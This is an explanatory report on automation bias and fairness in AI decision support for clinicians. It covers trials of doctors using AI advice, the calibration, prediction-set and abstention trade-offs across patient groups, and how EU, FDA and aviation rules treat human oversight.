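The effort of checking an alarm encourages doctors to dismiss it, but the paperwork required to overrule one can encourage them to accept it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI flags it as highly suspicious. To overrule the AI, she must document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a tissue sample. If she overrules it and it proves right, the patient suffers and she may have to answer for it. Ordering the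 sample is easier for her, though the patient may not need it. Doctors may therefore accept too much or too little advice depending on which choice their hospital makes more work.

### Does it help to decide first?

Cognitive forcing is any procedure that makes a person think a case through before accepting an easy answer. With an AI, this usually means having her record her own decision before she sees the advice. This should weaken anchoring, because her first answer can't start from the AI's.

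Schlicker and colleagues tested whether stating an opinion first protects people's accuracy. They randomly assigned half of their 48 participants to classify each heart sound before seeing the AI's advice. Deciding first did not improve overall accuracy. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who decided first got 52% right, while those who saw the advice first got 65% right. The researchers had expected the opposite. Each group had only 24 people, so the size of this gap is uncertain. The researchers also paired each sound in that block with a picture of a different recording, which may itself have confused participants. But the final answers of participants who decided first were still less accurate than their unassisted ones, so stating an opinion first did not protect their accuracy.

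Having doctors decide before they see the AI's advice may be more useful to the hospital than to the doctor. In the heart sound example, an AI that falls from 90% to 60% accuracy would disagree with doctors in 45% of cases instead of 30%. One doctor could easily miss that change over ten recordings, but a hospital that collected first answers from all its doctors would have a good chance of detecting it after about 80 recordings. The hospital would not have to wait for confirmed diagnoses, but it would need the doctors' first answers, because doctors will agree with much of the advice once they have seen it. Schlicker and colleagues also argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect such failures.

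Evidence from outside AI is also discouraging. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial by Sherbino and colleagues in which cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

### A language model as a second opinion

Simply giving doctors a language model may not help them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could consult one with physicians who had only their usual resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model alone had a median score of 92%, against 74% for physicians without it. Evidently, the physicians either didn't get much of the right advice the model could give or didn't use it. One proposed reason is that they didn't know how to prompt it well.

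Everett, Bunning and colleagues later tested a more structured system on 70 American doctors, using the same written cases (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). The doctor and a GPT-4 model each assessed the case, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. The model went first in one group and second in the other.

| How the doctors worked | Average score |
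|---|---|
| Usual resources only | 75% |
| Doctor first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first, then the doctor | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Doctors did better with either arrangement than with the usual resources. The three-point difference between the arrangements was not significant, but the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that affect a patient most directly, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the model's advice came first. As with the heart sounds, doctors gained nothing measurable by deciding first. But the advice in this trial was usually good, so doctors who relied on it more would tend to score higher. With a poor model, doctors might do better by deciding first.

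The second opinion also carried a risk when the doctor went first, because the model received her answers even though it was supposed to analyse the case independently. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. A doctor could easily mistake this agreement for independent confirmation. A designer could avoid the problem by withholding the doctor's answers until the model has finished its own list.

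Among doctors who assessed the case before seeing the model's opinion, that opinion raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The cases were written descriptions, so nobody knows whether the errors it introduced would have been more serious in practice than the ones it corrected.

### Training, explanations and withheld advice

Teaching doctors about AI does not make them immune to its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan whose participants had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the participants, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician reports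 that about 70% of the 44 physicians consulted ChatGPT and that those who received the flawed recommendations scored significantly lower.

Some of that drop would have occurred even if the physicians had rejected every planted error, because the other group received correct advice on those three cases and they did not. A third group with no AI would have shown whether the errors did harm or just failed to help. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The course covered language models in general. Training people on the specific failures of the system they will use might work better, as the prostate cancer project's advice about mild grades suggests, but a controlled test of this with professionals is hard to find.

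Explanations should help experts more than novices, because experts can recognise bad reasons, but there is little evidence from experts. Rosbach and colleagues showed pathologists which cells the AI had counted as tumour and example images that illustrated its reasoning, and the pathologists still abandoned 38 correct answers. All of them saw these explanations, so the number might have been higher without them. *A surgical approach to building impactful artificial intelligence* compares two studies of AI that analyses surgical videos. Both found that the AI improved accuracy, but the results varied with the users' expertise and the quality of the AI's explanations.

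Extra visual information may also hinder experts. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched videos of operations with or without an AI overlay. In one video, certified surgeons recognised an injury 70.4% of the time with the overlay and 84.6% without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Less qualified surgeons did better with the overlay. The overlay may have disturbed the certified surgeons' usual way of searching the picture, but the researchers call this explanation speculative.

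Another remedy is for the system to give no advice when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study with clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice overall but increased false negatives, cases in which a patient's condition goes undetected. Clinicians may have taken the lack of advice as reassurance, as a doctor might when Epic's program gives no score because a blood count is missing.

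### When do two partners beat the better one?

A person and an AI achieve complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that this depends on whether the two make mistakes on the same cases, and proposes that hospitals measure this overlap before relying on clinicians to catch the model's errors.

Suppose a doctor is wrong in 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and an AI is wrong in 100. If she accepted every recommendation, 100 errors would remain. The pair can do better only if she rejects the AI's advice in some of the cases where she was right and it was wrong. The number of such cases depends on how many errors the two share. Suppose also that when the AI is right and she is wrong, she accepts its correction 90% of the time.

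| Cases both get wrong | Cases in which only the doctor is right | Right answers she must keep to match the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 18 of 80 (23%) |
| 80 | 20 | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| 100 | 0 | Impossible |

With an overlap of 20, the number expected by chance, even a doctor who usually defers too easily can improve on the AI. With an overlap of 80, she can improve on it only if she resists wrong advice more often than not while still accepting nearly all of the right advice. With complete overlap, she can only make the AI's results worse. Total accuracy is the same in all three rows, so a hospital that knew only that its doctors were 80% accurate and its AI 90% accurate could not tell which row described them.

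Most trials with professionals did not find complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors using the model scored well above their unaided level but no better than the model alone. In Schlicker and colleagues' trial, participants did worse than the AI when it was 90% accurate. When its accuracy fell, they did better than the AI but worse than they would have done without it.

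This fits the broadest summary of the evidence, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in decision tasks, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person to a better AI tended to lower its accuracy.

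Those averages cover many kinds of tasks and participants, and they don't imply that a hospital should remove the doctor when its AI becomes more accurate than she is. She may notice a rash that nobody recorded, and a few of the errors she prevents may matter more than all those she adds. But the hospital can't assume that her presence makes decisions more accurate. It has to compare the doctor and AI together with each of them alone, on the same kinds of patients, and repeat the comparison when either changes.

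## Is the help the same for every group of people affected?

When a hospital compares its doctors' accuracy with and without an AI, the average over all patients can hide serious harm to a small group. If women who have just given birth are 1% of patients, doctors' accuracy for them could fall from 70% to 50% and lower the average by only 0.2 percentage points.

An AI can help some groups less than others because its advice is less accurate for them, its uncertainty estimates are less accurate for them, or operators rely on its advice differently. Researchers have documented all three causes.

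In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used an image model to name people's occupations from photographs. The model was most accurate for people who looked under 25 and least accurate for those who looked over 65, a gap of 22.2 percentage points.

The same model's uncertainty estimates were also more reliable for some age groups than for others. Its prediction sets contained the right occupation 89.7% of the time overall, close to the 90% target, but coverage differed by 11.4 points between age groups. A model that is less accurate for older people could still estimate its uncertainty accurately, for example by reporting 60% confidence if it is right about only 60% of them.

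*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sittig and colleagues in which clinicians accepted alerts more often for patients over 65 and for those with many medications or chronic conditions. This may be good judgement, since a missed warning can do more harm to a frail patient. But if the alerts are equally accurate at every age, clinicians disregard a larger share of the correct ones for younger patients. Comparable measurements of reliance by race or sex are hard to find.

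### Calibration within groups

A program is calibrated within groups if its percentages are accurate for each group separately. In symbols,

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *v*, *G* = *g*) = *v*, for every score *v* and group *g*,

where *Y* is 1 if the patient has the condition, *S* is the program's score and *G* is the patient's group. The sepsis program described earlier failed this test, because its 80% meant 40% for new mothers and 84% for everyone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, point out that such a program gives the decision-maker a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

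*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that calibration within groups is a property of the score, whatever anyone later decides. A developer can therefore check it for a decision support system without modelling the doctor. The paper also warns about measurement bias, since researchers routinely compare groups of different sizes. Suppose a perfectly calibrated program assigns a 20% risk to each of 50 new mothers and 5,000 other patients. By chance alone, the observed rate will differ from 20% by about 4.5 points on average for the new mothers and about 0.5 points for the others, so the program will usually look worse calibrated for the smaller group even though it isn't.

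Checking a few broad groups can also miss a problem where they overlap. Suppose a program gives 20% to 400 patients:

| | Had sepsis, under 60 | Had sepsis, 60 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| Men | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| Total | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |

The program is calibrated for women, men, younger patients and older patients, but its score of 20% is too low for older women and too high for older men. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, requires a program to be approximately calibrated for every group in a large collection of overlapping groups. The developer searches for a group and a score at which the stated and observed rates differ by more than a chosen tolerance, corrects those predictions, and repeats the search. Here, she would raise the 20% score to 30% for older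 women. Each correction reduces the average squared error, so the process eventually ends.

More groups require more data, and the search can cover only groups that the records identify.

### Why calibration conflicts with equal error rates

People who call a program fair may also mean that it makes mistakes equally often in each group. Equal error rates generally conflict with calibration within groups. For example, a program that gives every patient a sepsis probability of either 10% or 60% is calibrated within age groups if both percentages are accurate for older and younger patients alike.

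| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Have sepsis | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Given 60% | 60, of whom 36 have sepsis | 20, of whom 12 have sepsis |
| Given 10% | 40, of whom 4 have sepsis | 80, of whom 8 have sepsis |
| Missed cases (sepsis, but given 10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| False alarms (no sepsis, but given 60%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

At the earlier 20% threshold for an intensive care bed, a doctor who follows the program misses sepsis four times as often in younger patients as in older ones. Older patients without sepsis are four times as likely as younger ones to get a bed they don't need. Both groups have grounds for complaint, even though a given percentage means the same chance of sepsis in each.

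Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no better formula could remove the conflict. They consider average scores, which generalise error rates. Let *x* be the average score of patients without sepsis and *y* the average score of patients with it, and suppose each is the same in both groups. If the program is calibrated within a group, that group's scores must add up to its number of sepsis cases:

60*x* + 40*y* = 40 for the older patients,

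80*x* + 20*y* = 20 for the younger patients.

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so the program gives 0% to everyone without sepsis and 100% to everyone with it. A program can therefore have all three properties only if it predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a program can come close to having all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the condition is nearly equally common in both groups. The result also applies to scores that people assign. Other researchers proved a version for yes-or-no predictions at about the same time.

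The theorem came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Critics found that it tended to make different errors for Black and white defendants, and defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both.

A hospital could still choose to equalise one kind of error, but here that would cause more harm than it prevents. To cut missed cases among the younger patients from 40% to 10%, it would have to find 6 of the 8 septic patients to whom the program gave a 10% chance of sepsis. The program cannot distinguish them from the other 72 patients with that score, so the hospital would have to give beds to about 60 of the 80 at random, about 54 of whom would not have sepsis. False alarms among younger patients would rise from 10% to 78%. If a missed case counts as 4 units of harm and an unnecessary bed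 as 1, the change would prevent 24 units of harm and cause 54. A new blood test that separated sepsis from other conditions in younger patients could reduce both kinds of error.

### Equal coverage and unequal benefit

Many researchers judge the fairness of prediction sets by equal coverage, a standard Romano and colleagues proposed in 2020. The developer calibrates the sets separately for each group so that they contain the right answer equally often for every group, such as 90% of the time. Cresswell and colleagues tested whether equal coverage leads people to make fairer decisions.

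They recruited 600 people for three tasks, with 200 in each:

| Task | Possible answers | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Name the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second | 20 | Apparent age: under 25, 25–65, over 65, unknown |
| Name a person's occupation from a short biography | 10 | Women and men |
| Name the emotion in a voice recording | 8 | Women and men |

The groups are the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, not the participants. For each task, 50 participants worked without AI, 50 saw ordinary conformal sets, which use one threshold for everybody, 50 saw sets with equal coverage across groups, and 50 saw "average-*k*" sets, which use a single cut-off to reach a chosen average length and have no coverage guarantee. The target coverage was 90% for all the sets. Participants did 20 practice cases and then 50 that counted, and saw the right answer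 after each.

The measure of unfairness, called disparate impact, is the difference in how much the sets help. For each group *a* and type of set *t*, the researchers calculate

*δ*(*t*, *a*) = accuracy with the sets − accuracy without AI,

and then subtract the smallest *δ* of any group from the largest. If the sets raised accuracy by 6 points for younger people and 1 point for older people, the disparate impact would be 5 points.

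The formal analysis used a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each case and for each participant giving many answers. For each group, the model estimates an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with the sets divided by the odds without them. The "benefit ratio" below is the largest group odds ratio divided by the smallest, so 1 means the groups benefit equally.

| Task | Type of set | Coverage gap (points) | Gap in average length (answers) | Benefit ratio |
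|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Ordinary | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs | Equal coverage | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Photographs | Average-*k* | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Ordinary | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Equal coverage | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Biographies | Average-*k* | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Recordings | Ordinary | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Recordings | Equal coverage | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
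| Recordings | Average-*k* | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, the benefit was less equal with equal-coverage sets than with ordinary ones. Ordinary sets helped participants about equally with recordings of women's and men's voices (odds ratios of 1.34 and 1.36), while equal-coverage sets helped much more with women's voices (1.43 and 1.12). For photographs of people over 65, participants with equal-coverage sets had slightly lower odds of being right than those with no AI (odds ratio of 0.91), but the difference was not statistically significant.

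The researchers attribute the result to the length of the sets. The model's predictions are less certain for older people, so their sets must include more answers than younger people's to reach 90% coverage. People choose more accurately from short sets, especially those with a single answer, so equal coverage gives the most useful sets to the group for which the model already performs best. Equalising coverage widened the gap in average length from 0.75 answers to 3.16 in the photograph task.

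This explanation doesn't fit the biographies. Average-*k* sets were almost exactly the same length for women and men, yet their benefit was as unequal as with equal coverage. The photograph results are also uncertain. Only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs showed people over 65, so each participant saw about three. Chance alone will also usually push the ratio of the best to the worst of four groups above 1. The agreement between the three tasks is therefore stronger evidence than any one ratio.

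The participants were members of the public who worked online for about £9.75 an hour. According to Cresswell and colleagues, more than half were in their twenties, and each right answer earned a bonus of one penny. None of the tasks called for professional training. A radiologist who gets a longer list of possible diagnoses for an older patient might order another test, but these participants could not.

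### Would sets of equal length be fairer?

Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving each group sets of the same average length, or giving each group single-answer sets equally often. They inferred this from the correlation between length and benefit, and did not test sets made equal in length across groups.

If a developer shortens older patients' sets of possible diagnoses to match younger patients', coverage becomes unequal because the older patients' sets will omit the right diagnosis more often. This could be dangerous where the set has to include any serious possibility, such as meningitis. The developer could instead lengthen the younger patients' sets, but that would make the help more equal only by making it less useful for younger patients, without improving it for older ones.

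*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of building sets on the same three tasks and a fourth, predicting income, with groups defined by race. Language models made the decisions in place of people. In all four tasks, the benefit tended to be more equal across groups for methods with more equal set lengths, and less equal for methods with more equal coverage. Each trend is based on only five methods.

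The language models are also an imperfect substitute for people. On the three tasks with human results, equal-coverage sets were less fair than ordinary ones whether people or models decided, but by different amounts. For the recordings, equal-coverage sets helped one group 28% more than the other when people decided and 79% more when a language model did.

The comparison also shows that the method with the most equal benefit can be less useful overall. Limiting the length of each set gave the most equal benefit for photographs and biographies, but the sets were longer on average and improved accuracy less than those from the other methods. Liu and colleagues prefer a method that sorts the possible answers into clusters of similar difficulty and sets one threshold per cluster, the same for every group of people. In their tests, it balanced usefulness and equality better.

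### Who loses when the system gives no advice?

Withholding uncertain advice can also widen the accuracy gap between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let models abstain on five datasets whenever their confidence was below a threshold. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose every time, but the worst-off group gained less than the others or lost accuracy.

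In one dataset, the model had to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. The model's accuracy on these patients sometimes rose and sometimes fell as it abstained more often.

This happens because the model is confident about many of its errors in the worst-off group. In this made-up example, the model gives an answer only when it is confident:

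| | Right answers | Confident right answers | Wrong answers | Confident wrong answers | Accuracy before abstaining | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid and a tube | 80 | 60 | 20 | 2 | 80% | 97% |
| Fluid, no tube | 50 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 50% | 40% |

Abstaining removes most of the errors for patients with a tube. For those without one, it removes more right answers than wrong ones.

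On another dataset, about whether one sentence follows from another, the models' accuracy in the worst-off group rose from 65% to 75% when they abstained on half of all cases. In the next-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. Abstaining worked much better, and helped every group, after Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate in each one. But this training requires the developer to know which group each training case belongs to.

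Brown and colleagues tested a more selective approach with emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and a hospital in Boston. A second model, the auditor, flagged predictions that were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain, and the system hid them. The two tasks were to predict at triage, the first assessment on arrival, whether a patient would need intensive care or die, and to predict at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days.

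The researchers took clinicians' original decisions from the records and simulated how those clinicians would have responded to the AI. The simulated clinicians changed a decision only when the AI's assessment of the patient was more serious than their own. They always accepted the more serious assessment for patients who were elderly, took several medications, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time for everyone else.

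The table gives the AUROC, the measure of discrimination described earlier, for a realistic AI. The last column shows the best of three methods for choosing what to hide.

| Task and hospital | Clinicians alone | AI alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
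| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Hiding predictions helped most at discharge, where the AI was worse than the clinicians and showing them every prediction lowered their performance. At triage, where the AI was better than the clinicians, hiding predictions reduced the AI's benefit.

To measure fairness, the researchers averaged the gaps between two groups in the rates of correct warnings and false alarms, then added the averages for race, age and gender. When the AI was better than the clinicians, decisions made with some predictions hidden were at least as fair as the clinicians' unaided decisions. When the clinicians were better, their unaided decisions were either fairer than those made with at least one of the hiding methods or not significantly different. With the realistic AI, hiding some predictions was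 often fairer than showing them all.

These results depend on the simulated clinicians. The rules for accepting a warning did not include race or gender, so the study could not show whether real clinicians respond differently to equally good advice for different racial or gender groups. The simulated clinicians also did not react to missing advice, as real ones might. Brown and colleagues call for a trial with clinicians, and warn that an auditor could deprive a group of the AI's benefits by hiding most of its predictions for that group.

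### Should error, coverage, benefit or harm be equal?

Equal coverage is a weak goal for decision support, because coverage describes the list that an operator sees and not what happens to the patient. Equal error rates are closer to what patients care about, but in the sepsis example, equalising missed cases caused more harm than it prevented. Equal benefit and equal harm concern outcomes directly, yet each can favour a design that helps nobody. Suppose a hospital chooses between three designs, and two groups of the same size currently suffer different amounts of harm:

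| Design | Harm per 100 patients, group 1 | Harm per 100 patients, group 2 | Benefit to each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 30 | – |
| A | 10 | 28 | 10 and 2 |
| B | 18 | 28 | 2 and 2 |
| C | 6 | 31 | 14 and −1 |

Only B gives both groups the same benefit, but A helps group 2 just as much and group 1 much more. The gap in harm between the groups is smallest with B or with no AI. C has the least total harm, but it achieves this by making group 2 worse off than before.

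A more defensible rule is to reject any design that leaves a group worse off than it would be without the AI, then choose the remaining design with the least harm to the group that suffers most. If two designs tie, the hospital should take the one with less harm overall, which here is A. This is a value judgement, and someone who cares only about total harm would choose C. But Cresswell and colleagues also say it would be unacceptable for doctors' use of prediction sets to leave some protected groups worse off. This rule still requires calibration within groups, because a doctor cannot weigh the harms for a patient if the percentage is wrong for people like that patient.

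Applying the rule requires outcomes for each group with and without the AI, which are difficult to get for small groups. A hospital would need about 1,100 patients from a group in each arm of a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in doctors' accuracy from 80% to 75%. If new mothers are 1% of emergency patients, the hospital would have to enrol about 220,000 patients to include enough new mothers, unless it recruited them specifically or pooled its results with other hospitals.

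## What do laws, regulators and courts expect?

Hospitals are unlikely to run trials that large unless they have to, and the main European and US rules on AI advice don't require such trials. These rules mostly cover what developers must tell users and whether users can overrule the system.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. It distinguishes the *provider*, usually the company that develops a system, from the *deployer*, such as a hospital that uses it. The requirements that matter most for advice are in Articles 13, 14 and 15.

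Article 15 requires the provider to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, maintain it throughout the system's life, and declare it in the instructions. The article doesn't set a minimum or specify a measure, so providers have wide discretion over both. For instance, Epic's second sepsis model had a much higher AUROC when scored per visit than when scored hour by hour, and a provider could declare only the higher figure.

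Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, including errors from their interaction with people. If a system keeps learning while in use, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. This risk would arise if a sepsis program learned from diagnoses that its own alerts had influenced.

Under Article 13, the instructions must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also describe the data used to build and test the system and its performance for particular groups of people. These details would answer several of the questions pathologists asked Google's team. But "when appropriate" leaves it unclear whether the provider of a sepsis program would have to give results for women who have just given birth. And because the instructions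 go to the hospital, a doctor on her first shift may never read them.

None of the three articles mentions uncertainty or calibration. Article 13 comes closest, requiring information that helps deployers interpret the output, which could include how often outputs given with 80% confidence turn out to be right.

Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its advice, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

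The Act specifies an exact check only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 14 contains no such rule for a diagnosis.

### Requirements that start in 2027 and 2028

Providers do not have to meet these high-risk requirements yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The requirements will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. These include systems used in critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

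Providers of systems already on the market have to comply only if they change the design significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that first sold a sepsis program before August 2028 could therefore keep selling the same model to private hospitals without meeting Articles 13 to 15. Redesigning it could bring it under the Act, which gives the company a reason to avoid updates even though programs need them as patients and hospitals change.

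The requirements for medical devices may also change before they apply. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equal protection, and can then limit how parts of the AI Act apply to those products.

Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but the Omnibus added that they do not have to guarantee any individual's level of literacy.

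For some systems, coverage depends on whether they count as a "safety component". The Omnibus defines this as a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Software used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. However, a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) excludes software meant solely for user assistance, without limiting the exclusion to non-safety aspects.

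Software that forecasts pressure in a gas network could endanger people even if it only assists an operator who makes the final decision, as the company selling it might argue. An operator who relies on a wrong forecast may open a valve too late.

### When is medical software a device in the United States?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains when software that advises clinicians counts as a device. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding, but it interprets four criteria from a US statute. Software that meets all of them is not a device:

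1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. Its developer intends her to be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

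In FDA's view, software for urgent, critical decisions fails the fourth criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. FDA adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, FDA treats it as a device. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA still has not defined "time critical".

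The emergency doctor's sepsis program would almost certainly count as a device because she has only a few minutes to decide. If it also analysed continuous readings of the patient's pulse, it would fail the first criterion too.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing in plain language what the software is for, what inputs it needs, how they built and tested it, and which patients the data came from. The software should also show what is known and unknown about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted inputs. For example, it could display "no blood count yet", because a percentage alone would not show that the count is missing.

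This information lets a clinician check some parts of a recommendation more easily than others. She can see that the program used an old blood pressure reading, but she can't work out for herself whether a statistical model trained on thousands of patients should have produced 80% or 60%. The criterion concerns what the developer intends rather than what clinicians do. Developers "may need" usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether their software meets the criterion. If the software meets all four criteria, FDA does not regulate it as a device, so its developer may never have to show FDA that clinicians review the advice.

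That is a weak point, because experts can follow wrong advice even when they can see the basis for it, as the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment did. Software that fails a criterion comes under FDA's device rules, but this guidance does not cover what the developer must then prove.

### Proposals for aviation

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, the proposal covers two levels of AI. At Level 1, the AI assists a person, for example by suggesting a new heading to an air traffic controller. Level 2 is human–AI teaming, in which the two share the work more closely.

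EASA's guidelines on AI trustworthiness introduce learning assurance, which is evidence that the training data and process produced a model that does what its developer intended. They also introduce the operational design domain, which is the conditions the developer designed the system for, such as certain kinds of weather or traffic. The guidelines call for monitoring whether inputs stay within that domain, because test results from inside it are weak evidence about advice given outside it. They also treat an indication of an output's reliability, such as an uncertainty estimate, as part of explaining the output to the operator. The AI Act's three articles are less specific about uncertainty.

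EASA planned to follow these specifications with a second proposal in 2026, which would build the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aviation. Instead, the Omnibus amended seven articles of EU aviation law. Under the new wording in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission writes detailed rules for AI safety components. This gives the Commission more freedom than if it had to copy the requirements.

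### Machinery

The Omnibus treats machinery similarly. An AI that stops a factory press when it detects a worker's hand now comes mainly under the EU's machinery law, to avoid overlap with the AI Act. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law that protect people consistently with the AI Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission writes them, it is unclear how they will deal with workers who rely too much on a machine's warnings.

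### Is evidence of appropriate reliance required?

None of these rules clearly requires evidence that operators follow right advice and reject wrong advice.

| Rule | Status in October 2026 | What the operator should get | Evidence of appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Law, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | The system's accuracy and limits, a way to interpret and override advice, awareness of automation bias | Not explicitly |
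| FDA's guidance on clinical software | Final, not binding | The basis for each recommendation, including missing inputs | Usability tests in some cases, on whether clinicians can review the basis |
| EASA's specifications | Proposed in 2025, with a second proposal to follow | Explanations and support for working with the AI | Covers human factors, but depends on later rules for each part of aviation |
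| EU machinery law | AI requirements due to apply by August 2028 | Protection consistent with the AI Act's | Not yet known |

The AI Act could still come to require such evidence, because Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee a system "effectively". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares two ways of checking this. Using a checklist is simple but may pass oversight that doesn't work, while testing the overseers takes more effort and has to be adapted to the setting.

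The choice matters because a checklist can miss large differences between hospitals. Suppose two hospitals use the same program, train their doctors about automation bias and provide an override button. Both would pass, even if doctors at one reject 8 of every 10 wrong recommendations and doctors at the other reject 1 in 10.

To check whether doctors trust a program appropriately, a regulator could require a test with errors planted in the program's advice. A trust questionnaire wouldn't be enough, since no theory establishes what score would be right. Suppose the regulator wanted evidence that doctors reject more than half of the wrong advice. If they actually reject 70% of it, the test would need about 47 independent cases of wrong advice to have an 80% chance of showing that they reject more than half. It would also need cases of right advice, because otherwise doctors who rejected everything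 would pass. Such a test is far smaller than a trial of patient outcomes, though doctors may behave differently when they know they're being tested.

### Overseers who can't catch the errors

Lawmakers have two reasons to require a human overseer. She may catch errors, and she can be held accountable for those she misses. Critics object that an overseer in name only can be blamed for errors she had no realistic way to catch.

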